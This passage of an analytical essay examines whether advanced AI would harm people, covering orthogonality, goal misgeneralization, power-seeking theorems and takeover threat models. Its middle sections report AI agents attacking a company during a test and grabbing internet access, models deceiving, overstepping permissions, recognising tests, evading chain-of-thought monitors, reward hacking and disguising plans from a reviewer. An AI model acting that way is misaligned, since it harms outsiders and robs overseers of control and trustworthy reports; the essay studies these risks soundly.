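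### Why walking is harder than arithmetic

Computers could beat people at arithmetic long before they could cross a cluttered room. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and Moravec explained it in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* in 2008. Our ancestors had to find food, escape predators and look after their young, so hundreds of millions of years of evolution made the brain a superb special-purpose machine for recognising things and moving about. Arithmetic made no difference to survival, and we do it clumsily, by picturing numbers as shapes, with brain tissue that evolved for other purposes. Seeing feels easier than arithmetic because we don't notice most of the work it involves.

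Moravec estimated how much computing that hidden work requires. The image-processing layer of the retina weighs about 0.02 grams and detects edges or motion about ten million times a second. From his experience with robot vision, he reckoned that a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion a second for the whole retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as this layer, so matching it would take roughly 100 trillion instructions a second. This estimate is rough at best, because it assumes that all brain tissue does about as much computing per gram as the retina.

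Using this yardstick, he expected robots to match the abilities of increasingly intelligent animals. By 2010, robots as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, would be able to dust, deliver parcels and take out the rubbish. Robots with the abilities of mice and monkeys would follow, and by 2040 a freely moving machine would have the intellectual capabilities of a human being. No such household robots arrived in 2010. Progress has also not followed the order he expected, since programs reached research mathematics without first matching the abilities of lizards, mice and monkeys.

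Moravec said it would count against his view if computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain and robots still lacked some animal skill. Scientists would then have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack. Such an ability would support the hope that machines will always need people. But slow progress in robotics could equally come from a shortage of the right experience. Language models can learn from vast amounts of writing on the internet, and there is no comparable record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet plate.

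### What a robot would have to do to replace a worker

Robots have long been good at impressive demonstrations. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego and drove itself more than 95% of the way. But the remaining few per cent of such a journey can be a hundred miles, and a haulage firm that needs a driver for those miles can't send the truck out without one.

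Firms that tried to sell mobile robots to factories soon found that buyers wanted much more. Some robots worked perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs, and the customers sent them back. Moravec concluded that a robot had to run for about six months without a fault. Buyers also wanted a reasonable price and a machine they could set to a new task without a specialist. Some robots of the time ran faultlessly for years, but only on routes laid out in advance, where even a blocked corridor could stop them.

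When a video shows a robot doing a task, it is still sensible to ask how many attempts the makers filmed, whether the robot had seen the room before, whether anyone was steering it, and what happened when it dropped something. Small failure rates add up. A robot that handles each object correctly 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of handling a hundred objects without a mistake. It also can't always start again after a mistake, as a program can after a failed proof, because plates it drops may break.

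Strength and speed are a separate matter, because cranes could outlift people and trains could outrun them long before there were computers. If a robot wins a race, its makers have solved balance, motors and batteries for running, but that may not help it change a baby's nappy or find a leak behind a wall. Moravec thought in 2008 that mechanical arms were already good enough for manual work, but that robots lacked the brains to use them.

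If he was right, machines' physical abilities could catch up quickly. Engineers can copy a new skill to every robot of the same design, while each human apprentice has to start from the beginning. Moravec also expected later robots to rehearse jobs in simulation, and Genewein and colleagues point out that the supply of simulated experience grows with computing power. AI that is very good at programming might help build better simulators. But wet plates and crumpled clothes are hard to simulate accurately, and even very clever designers would need metal, motors and time to make a million robots.

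Some dangers don't depend on machines matching people physically. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that a machine could take power without robots by working through computer networks and people it paid, persuaded or deceived. Many office workers could likewise lose their jobs to software alone. Hibbard's truck drivers are partly protected because their work includes physical tasks, such as securing the load and dealing with a burst tyre.

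Running a world without people would demand much more of machines. They would have to mine copper, lay cables, replace pumps and repair one another in places that had not been prepared for them. Until they can, they depend on people for physical work, much as Butler's engines did. Even a superintelligence that had taken over the world by persuasion alone would still need electricians, and so would have a reason to keep them alive.

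## Whether the goals of machines would include human interests

A superintelligence that needed electricians might protect them only until robots could do the wiring, unless it also pursued their welfare for its own sake. Philosophers call a goal final if an agent pursues it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent pursues it because it helps with something else, as the electricians' survival does here.

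### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that high intelligence would not by itself give a machine any particular final goal. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph, one for intelligence and one for final goals, with a possible agent at nearly every point. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any end.

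The best-known illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became superintelligent, it might turn the whole Earth into paperclips, people included. It would do this because it had a use for the material, not because it hated anybody, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Bostrom also imagined machines devoted to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or endlessly calculating the digits of pi. He thought such machines would be easier to build than one with human values, because their goals are simple.

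He allowed a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal in memory, and an intelligent machine with an urgent goal of becoming stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, but people sometimes use it as if it were about which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly objects that this makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends the more practical claim that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of superintelligence. But even this claim doesn't establish which goals builders will choose, or which ones their methods will produce.

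### Thoughts a Go player never has

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence but deny that it supports the usual argument that AI threatens human extinction. The first premise of that argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon think that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. In the first, it means general intelligence of the kind people have, but more of it. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a superintelligence presumably could too. In the second, it means only instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal.

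A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence but is harmless because it can reason only about the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to notice that would fail to notice that some things matter more than chess. They imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo, which in the usual story could work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances. They find it arbitrary to assume that the same machine would never conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that it should avoid stabbing people because stabbing hurts them.

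Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, but whether it would accept them depends on what "better" means. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is no better than breaking it, other things being equal, and a very clever machine would see this because intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe falsehoods. If "better" means "causes less suffering", the machine could agree that keeping promises is better and carry on as before, because suffering has no bearing on its goal.

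Asking the machine to reflect on its goal wouldn't obviously help. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep its current goal. Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise, if the maximiser adopts the new goal, and threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximiser then switches because doing so leads to more paperclips.

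People sometimes change their final goals after thinking about them, and Müller and Cannon expect that someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as a waste of a life. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, gives two possible answers. One is that a machine's final goal may be like the human drive to eat or breathe, which people don't reason themselves out of. The other is that people and machines may differ, because training fixes a machine's goals by a process separate from its reasoning.

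These replies show that reflection need not make a machine care about people. But they are strongest for a machine with one clear, stable goal, and Häggström concedes that assuming such goals are possible makes part of his case circular. A machine with a jumble of half-formed aims might revise some in light of others, which could be better or worse for us.

Müller and Cannon expect that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

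### Whether moral truth would protect people

A superintelligence might care about people because it had discovered that it ought to. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones, which people discover rather than invent. If the comparison holds, machines and people have a "decent chance" of agreeing about morality. The paper suggests they might also agree because machines adopt the moral values that evolution produced in us.

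According to Häggström, the first route requires that objective moral truths exist, that a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about all three requirements. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truth, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards the view that moral judgement necessarily brings motivation or a reason to act. Based on those figures alone, the share who held both views could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truth are less likely to hold the view about motivation, which would put the share towards the lower end.

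Dung argues that even if moral judgement always motivates, this might not save anyone. A professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice but be completely unmoved by it. Philosophers who think that moral judgement always motivates don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that the professor is only using moral words, without making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, but describing the machine differently wouldn't stop it from killing.

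A machine that acted on the moral truth might also be bad for people. Bostrom has considered the possibility that pleasure is the only good. If so, a superintelligence that acted on this would rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, and it would replace human brains because they do so very inefficiently. As a compromise, he suggested keeping the Milky Way for people and using the other galaxies to produce pleasure.

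A more promising argument doesn't rely on moral truth. Dung reports a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton points to psychopaths, who have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a machine that learned enough to be superintelligent would probably also learn some moral sensitivity. Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as having moral goals. That is true, but Railton's idea has the advantage that researchers can test it on the machines people actually train.

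*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) likewise rejects the separation of intelligence from values, and calls the paperclip scenario "highly unrealistic" because it depends on that separation. On this view, classical decision theory simply assumes that an agent's knowledge and values are independent. The criticism may be right about how real minds develop, but intelligence and values can develop together without including any concern for outsiders, as they did in wolves, which evolved no concern for sheep.

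### What a score leaves out

Developers can't rely on intelligence to give a machine the right goals, so they have to instil them. Most leading AI systems are trained partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Dung sees this as a practical counterpart of the orthogonality thesis, because developers can train a system to excel at almost any scoring rule, even a silly one. Some systems that play video games have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether training on any scoring rule could give a machine all the abilities of a superintelligence. If some rules couldn't, the goals a superintelligence could have would be limited.

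The simplest way training can leave people out is through a score that omits something they care about. Suppose an agency sends a carer to visit frail people at home. It asks a machine to plan her 480-minute working day and scores the plan by the number of visits. The patients need time with her, but the score doesn't include it.

| Timetable | Travel per visit | Length of visit | Visits (the score) | Total minutes of care |
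|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 min | 30 min | 10 | 300 |
| Better routes | 10 min | 30 min | 12 | 360 |
| Shorter visits | 10 min | 10 min | 24 | 240 |
| Very short visits | 10 min | 2 min | 40 | 80 |

The machine first plans better routes, which saves travelling time and raises both the score and the amount of care. A manager who tested it at this stage would be pleased. Once the routes can't get any shorter, the machine raises its score by shortening visits. By the last row, the score is four times what it was at the start, and patients get little more than a quarter of the care. A less capable machine that never found the option of two-minute visits would have done less harm.

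The agency could require visits of at least 30 minutes. The machine might then send a different carer every day, or skip the patients who live furthest away, because the score still doesn't measure familiarity or fairness. Each correction helps, but the agency has to think of everything that matters, or notice each omission in time to correct it.

### The wrong lesson from the right score

Training can also fail when the score is exactly right. Suppose the agency stops counting visits and has doctors assess how well each patient is doing. During training, every patient can use a telephone and calls to complain if the machine neglects them. A machine that learned to prevent complaints would then make the same daily plans as one that learned to look after people, and the doctors would give both top marks.

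The agency then takes on patients with advanced dementia, who can't telephone to complain. The machine that learned to prevent complaints sends its carers elsewhere. It still plans as well as before, but the goal it learned matched the intended one only in training situations.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a harmless real example. They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

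Correcting the score helps the patients whose visits are too short, but it doesn't help those with dementia, because the score in their case was never wrong. To help them, the agency would have to train the machine on patients who can't complain, or look inside the machine to find out what it had learned. But the agency would first have to suspect a problem, and it would find no sign of one in the machine's record.

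### The case that language models already share our values

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn their habits from people, unlike the imagined paperclip maximiser. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of human writing, much of which concerns what people find fair, cruel or kind. They then train them to give answers that people judge helpful and harmless. In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that human values are among the easier things for such a system to learn. They reasoned that basic morality appears throughout the text and is simple enough for young children to learn, so a model should learn it early in training, before it is clever enough to deceive anyone about its goals.

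Belrose and Pope also think that developers have much more control over a model than parents have over a child. Parents can only respond to the behaviour they see, while developers can adjust every connection in the model's network, put the model through the same situation thousands of times, and wipe its memory in between. Evolution could rely only on the brain's fairly crude system of rewards, yet most people grow up caring about their friends and families.

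*Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that training doesn't pick a goal at random from all the possible ones, most of which may leave people out. If counting possibilities were enough to predict the result of training, neural networks should be useless on anything new, because far more networks fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and succeed elsewhere. In practice, networks often do very well on new examples. Bostrom himself thought that a digital mind copied from a human brain might inherit its motives. A language model has much more to do with people than a machine that counts sand does, though it isn't a copy of a brain.

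Later work adds some support. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) drew on 13,058 moments from 783 works of science fiction in which an AI or robot makes a decision. A language model labelled the reasons for the bad decisions, and the most common were misinterpreted instructions (14.8%) and utilitarian calculation (14.6%). Modern language models mostly disagreed with the fictional machines and agreed with people. *SciFi-Benchmark* takes this as evidence against the orthogonality thesis and argues that a machine that makes silly mistakes about its instructions is unlikely to become powerful in general.

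That last point is persuasive against one version of the paperclip story, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and the machine fails to understand that he wants to stay alive. It doesn't address the version in which the machine does understand this. A model needs to understand kindness to predict what a kind person would write, but it can do this without being kind. In METR's tests, o3 cheated in ways that it could recognise as unwanted.

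Belrose and Pope can reply that this is why developers go on to train models for helpfulness. On this view, a model that reliably acts on what it knows about kindness, in every situation anyone can devise, is moved by kindness in the only sense that matters for safety. This seems right but incomplete, because people's ratings are also a score, and a score can omit things. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, training will reward flattery. Raters also tend to judge how well an answer serves the person who asked, and may never hear from anyone else it affects. A model trained this way could learn to serve its users and still take no account of other people.

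### What present models do

A model's good conduct may be fairly easy to disturb. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaw. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect almost vanished when they used much the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a class, so it was apparently the deception that spread to other subjects.

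Both sides can use this result. It supports Belrose and Pope to the extent that the model seems to have learned good and bad conduct as connected wholes, so that training it to be honest in one area might improve its conduct in others. It is also alarming, because a fairly small set of bad examples in one narrow area was enough to produce talk of enslaving people. The training was unusual, though, and giving such an answer in a conversation is very different from trying to enslave anyone.

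A subtler bias is more relevant to whether machines would disregard people. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films, with one description in each pair written by a person and the other by a language model. The models tended to choose the option described by a machine, and did so more strongly than human judges. If firms let such models choose suppliers or job applicants, people who write for themselves could lose out even if nobody intended it. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old. The human comparison also can't entirely rule out that the machine-written descriptions were better in some way that affected the models' choices but not the people's.

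As models do more work on their own, their goals increasingly affect people who don't use them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The agents ignored an outsider's interests in pursuit of a test score.

Two months later OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking first. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less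 prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. OpenAI had yet to establish why the model's behavior had worsened. Training may have rewarded finished tasks and put too little weight on whether the model stayed within its permissions, just as the agency's score put too little weight on the length of visits.

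The decision also shows that designers can notice a bad change and act on it, which Bostrom's paperclip story leaves out. By November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The AI security company Gray Swan tested current models for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of any model, 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. With differences this large, a developer's choices must matter a great deal, and it is hard to regard cheating as an inevitable result of intelligence.

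However, models may behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the models' system card, the document in which a developer reports its own safety tests. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. A model that recognises tests could have a cheating rate of 0.8% in them and still cheat more often in ordinary use.

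Anthropic has become a little less confident about its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which Anthropic's models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". Opus 5.5 also shows how helpfulness can compete with outsiders' interests. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and it refused malicious requests least often. In November, thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its next model was still low.

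Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from the company's experience with earlier models, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It acknowledges that the company's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. Anthropic has a reason to rate its models as safe because it sells them, but its willingness to raise its published risk estimate counts in its favour.

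### Whether researchers can repair the failures

Training sometimes produces bad goals, which would matter less if they were easy to find and remove. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to fix such problems. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking, violations of privacy and reward hacking, and assigned five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to each. For up to 48 hours, the agents read the research literature, devised training methods and tested them on small language models. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

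Chen and colleagues designed the score to make omissions costly. Each failure had three to five tests, and for each test they calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

*share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)*

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would therefore have closed half the gap. They combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If a method closed 90% of the gap on one test and none on another, an ordinary average would give it 45%, but the geometric mean would give it zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving one kind of honesty and neglecting another.

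For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a further test the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they made the small models safer in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was hardly fair, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

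In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65% on a test covering all ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so its score doesn't reflect Sonnet 5's data alone. Even so, the result is good evidence for Belrose and Pope's view that developers can reshape a model's conduct with little effort.

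Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most often, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the cheating produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success, but they note that the agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

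These repairs depend on having a test for the failure, because the agent needs a score to improve. Chen and colleagues worry about failures too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test. They also did not check whether the repairs last through long further training on other tasks. Developers use such training to make models finish difficult jobs, and GPT-6.1 Astra got better at finishing jobs while getting worse at staying within its permissions.

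## Whether indifferent machines would harm, spare or trade with people

Suppose a very capable machine ends up with goals that give people no weight, and nobody catches the fault in time. It would harm people only if its activities interfered with something they need.

### Why almost any goal needs resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that such collisions are likely because machines with very different goals would seek many of the same things. A machine that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi would both get further with more energy and computers, and neither could continue if somebody switched it off. Russell illustrates the point about survival with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In 2012, Bostrom called instrumental goals like these "convergent", meaning that achieving them makes success more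 likely across a wide range of final goals and situations.

People could obstruct machines, because they use land, energy and metal that a machine could put to other uses, and they can switch machines off or build rivals to them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that strategic machines with the wrong objectives would by default have reasons to gain power and keep it. They would then work against anyone who wanted to stop them.

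The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued some of these instrumental goals, although nobody had told them to. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation of the attack, said they had worked hard to get better internet access. They often had no particular use for it in mind, but reasoned that it was a general capability that might help the group. Some agents also sacrificed their own working environments to pass information to the others, so they were protecting a shared project more than themselves. But they were still trying to do well on a test that people had set, and we can't tell from a few days of this behaviour whether they would have kept gathering resources indefinitely.

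### What the theorems about power prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) express part of the informal argument mathematically. They study an agent in a simplified world with a finite number of states, like the positions in a board game. A goal gives each state a reward, and the agent always follows the best plan for collecting rewards.

Suppose an agent can either switch off for good or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If the four final states have different rewards, "off" has the highest reward in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign those rewards. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would therefore stay on in the other three quarters. If it could settle in any of 999 other states, it would stay on in 99.9% of the assignments. The agent needs no fear of death to behave this way, because staying on lets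 it reach more of the states that might have the highest reward.

Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the best score an agent can reach from its current state, averaged over many possible goals. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect a score of 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, it can expect *n*/(*n* + 1), so more options mean more power. For most ways of shuffling the rewards, the best plan keeps more options open.

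These results assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its world and plans perfectly, which no real machine does. Turner's later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the results to many agents that plan less well, provided that changing a setting could redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to trained machines, but only to the extent that they pursue the reward they were trained on. The cases of mistaken goals in the previous section show that they may not pursue it.

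The theorems also don't establish that a machine would take anything from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anybody else. In some cases, their results imply that an agent would tend to leave things alone. An agent in a room with a vase, for example, tends not to smash it straight away, because it could still do so later but couldn't undo the damage. People are also hard to replace, so a machine that wanted to keep its options open would have some reason to spare them.

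### How much power is worth pursuing

Even if power is useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine would seize the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to claim that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, and very few people want nearly that much power.

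Thorstad's bank example is a good reason to doubt that every clever agent is dangerous, but it is less reassuring about an indifferent one. He leaves the bank alone because he cares about the people he would rob. An indifferent machine by definition doesn't care about people, so it would need some other reason to hold back, such as the risk of failure or a goal it could reach with little effort.

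Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is more damaging. He adds to the simplified world a region called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. It has a great many states, in each of which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The same method of shuffling rewards then implies that most goals would send the agent to Dreamland for ever, so people could neutralise a dangerous machine by telling it about the place. If we object that a clever agent would see that these states are much alike and value them about equally, we concede that the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. We can then no longer use it to predict that they will resist being switched off.

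Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much from shuffled goals about the goals machines will really have. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get a possible person who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Belrose and Pope made a similar complaint about counting the goals that training might produce. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

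In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later. He thinks these biases only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe, partly because a world without people might leave a machine with fewer agents to deal with and so fewer options. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the bias towards keeping the same desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

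In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest version of the original claim. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of results. When one position allows an agent to do everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. But real choices rarely take this form. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions that give it different kinds of influence over four possible futures. In the first, it can rule out any one future, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one future to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one future and likes the rest should take the first position, which guarantees a future it likes, while an agent that likes only one future should take the second, which gives it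 a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing more about an agent's goals, we can't say which position is more powerful.

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. Such power would let it bring about almost any future it wanted, so most goals give an agent reason to seek it, unless the alternative is already very good or trying to get it would set those goals back severely. Tarsney thinks that if future machines instead live among many others of comparable strength, the usefulness of power may be a relatively poor guide to what they will do. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't have to reduce another's. If each of several friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza. People and machines that wanted different things and wouldn't compromise could not all have such power.

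The argument from instrumental goals is therefore strongest for a machine that is far more capable than any rival, does not care about people, and has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. The argument is much weaker for today's systems, or for a machine that is one of many.

### Whether only evolution makes creatures dominate

Some critics think the worry comes from wrongly assuming that machines would have the drives of animals. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that evolution gave people a drive to survive and dominate because their ancestors had to compete, and that machines have no such history. The psychologist Steven Pinker has also argued that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a desire for power.

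Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it, but a machine could seek power without ambition. The agent in Turner and colleagues' model stays switched on because it can collect more reward that way. In an essay discussed below, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the even simpler example of the chess program Stockfish, which has no pride or aggression but fights for every pawn because pawns help it to win.

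A machine without an evolved drive for power might still be easier to bargain with. A person who loves power may cling to it when it no longer does him any good, but a machine that seeks power only as a means should give it up whenever something else serves its goal better.

### Why people might die as a side effect

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They expect training to produce strange preferences that nobody chose, which a superintelligence could satisfy better in a world without people. They consider whether it might keep us as workers, trading partners or pets, and conclude that it could find or make something that suited it better in each role.

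On this account, most of the deaths would be side effects of a machine's industry rather than acts of malice. A machine that covered the land with power stations and computers would destroy the farms, and the heat from its industry might make the planet uninhabitable anyway. The machine might also have a reason to kill people deliberately, since people who had built one superintelligence could build a competitor with different goals.

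Soares had earlier answered the objection that the rest of the solar system has far more to offer than we do. He argued that an indifferent machine could take both the asteroids and the Earth, and would take anything that was worth the effort. He added that a machine in a hurry might use the biosphere as fuel. Citing a figure from memory, he said that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day.

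If the biosphere holds about ten days' worth of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, a machine that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would receive that much energy in less than half a thousandth of a second. The biosphere would no longer matter to it as a source of energy, so the machine would have the most reason to burn forests at the beginning, when it had few other sources.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

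The Earth is a tiny target seen from the Sun. It is about 6,400 kilometres in radius and 150 million kilometres away, so its share of the Sun's light is easy to work out:

*Earth's share = (Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)²*

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A machine that collected all the rest would give up almost nothing, and some enthusiasts for rapid AI development have taken comfort in this.

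Yudkowsky replies to them in MIRI's 2024 *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time. The fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, but Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. A rich agent has many possible uses for any small sum and will choose the ones it cares about. Offering to sell Arnault something wouldn't necessarily help either, if he could get it for less elsewhere.

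A machine may have to give up more or less than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light to keep the Earth lit. The Earth moves, so the machine's light collectors would have to keep getting out of its way. If they couldn't, the machine would have to leave a permanent gap along the Earth's whole orbit, giving up about one part in 23,000 of the light. *On Eating the Sun* raises the possibility that a machine would want the Sun's matter more than its light, because matter holds a vast amount of energy and could be made into computers. People could then lose the Sun altogether, but a machine that wanted to keep them alive could replace it with a lamp. An ideal fusion-powered lamp that shone as much light on the Earth as the Sun does would burn less than 300 kilograms of hydrogen a second. Over five billion years, it would use roughly one part in 45 billion of the Sun's mass.

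Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Unlike the optimists, he concludes that people's survival would depend on whether the machine cared about them, not on the size of the solar system.

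### Why some machine might take everything

Many goals can be achieved without using all of a star's energy. A machine whose only goal was to make a cup of coffee, or to live quietly in the woods with one solar panel, would have no reason to interfere with people. Yudkowsky answers that its developers would consider such a machine a failure and build a more ambitious one. Even if one company stopped, its competitors would continue. People would be safe only if every superintelligence had modest goals, or if those that cared about people could restrain those that didn't.

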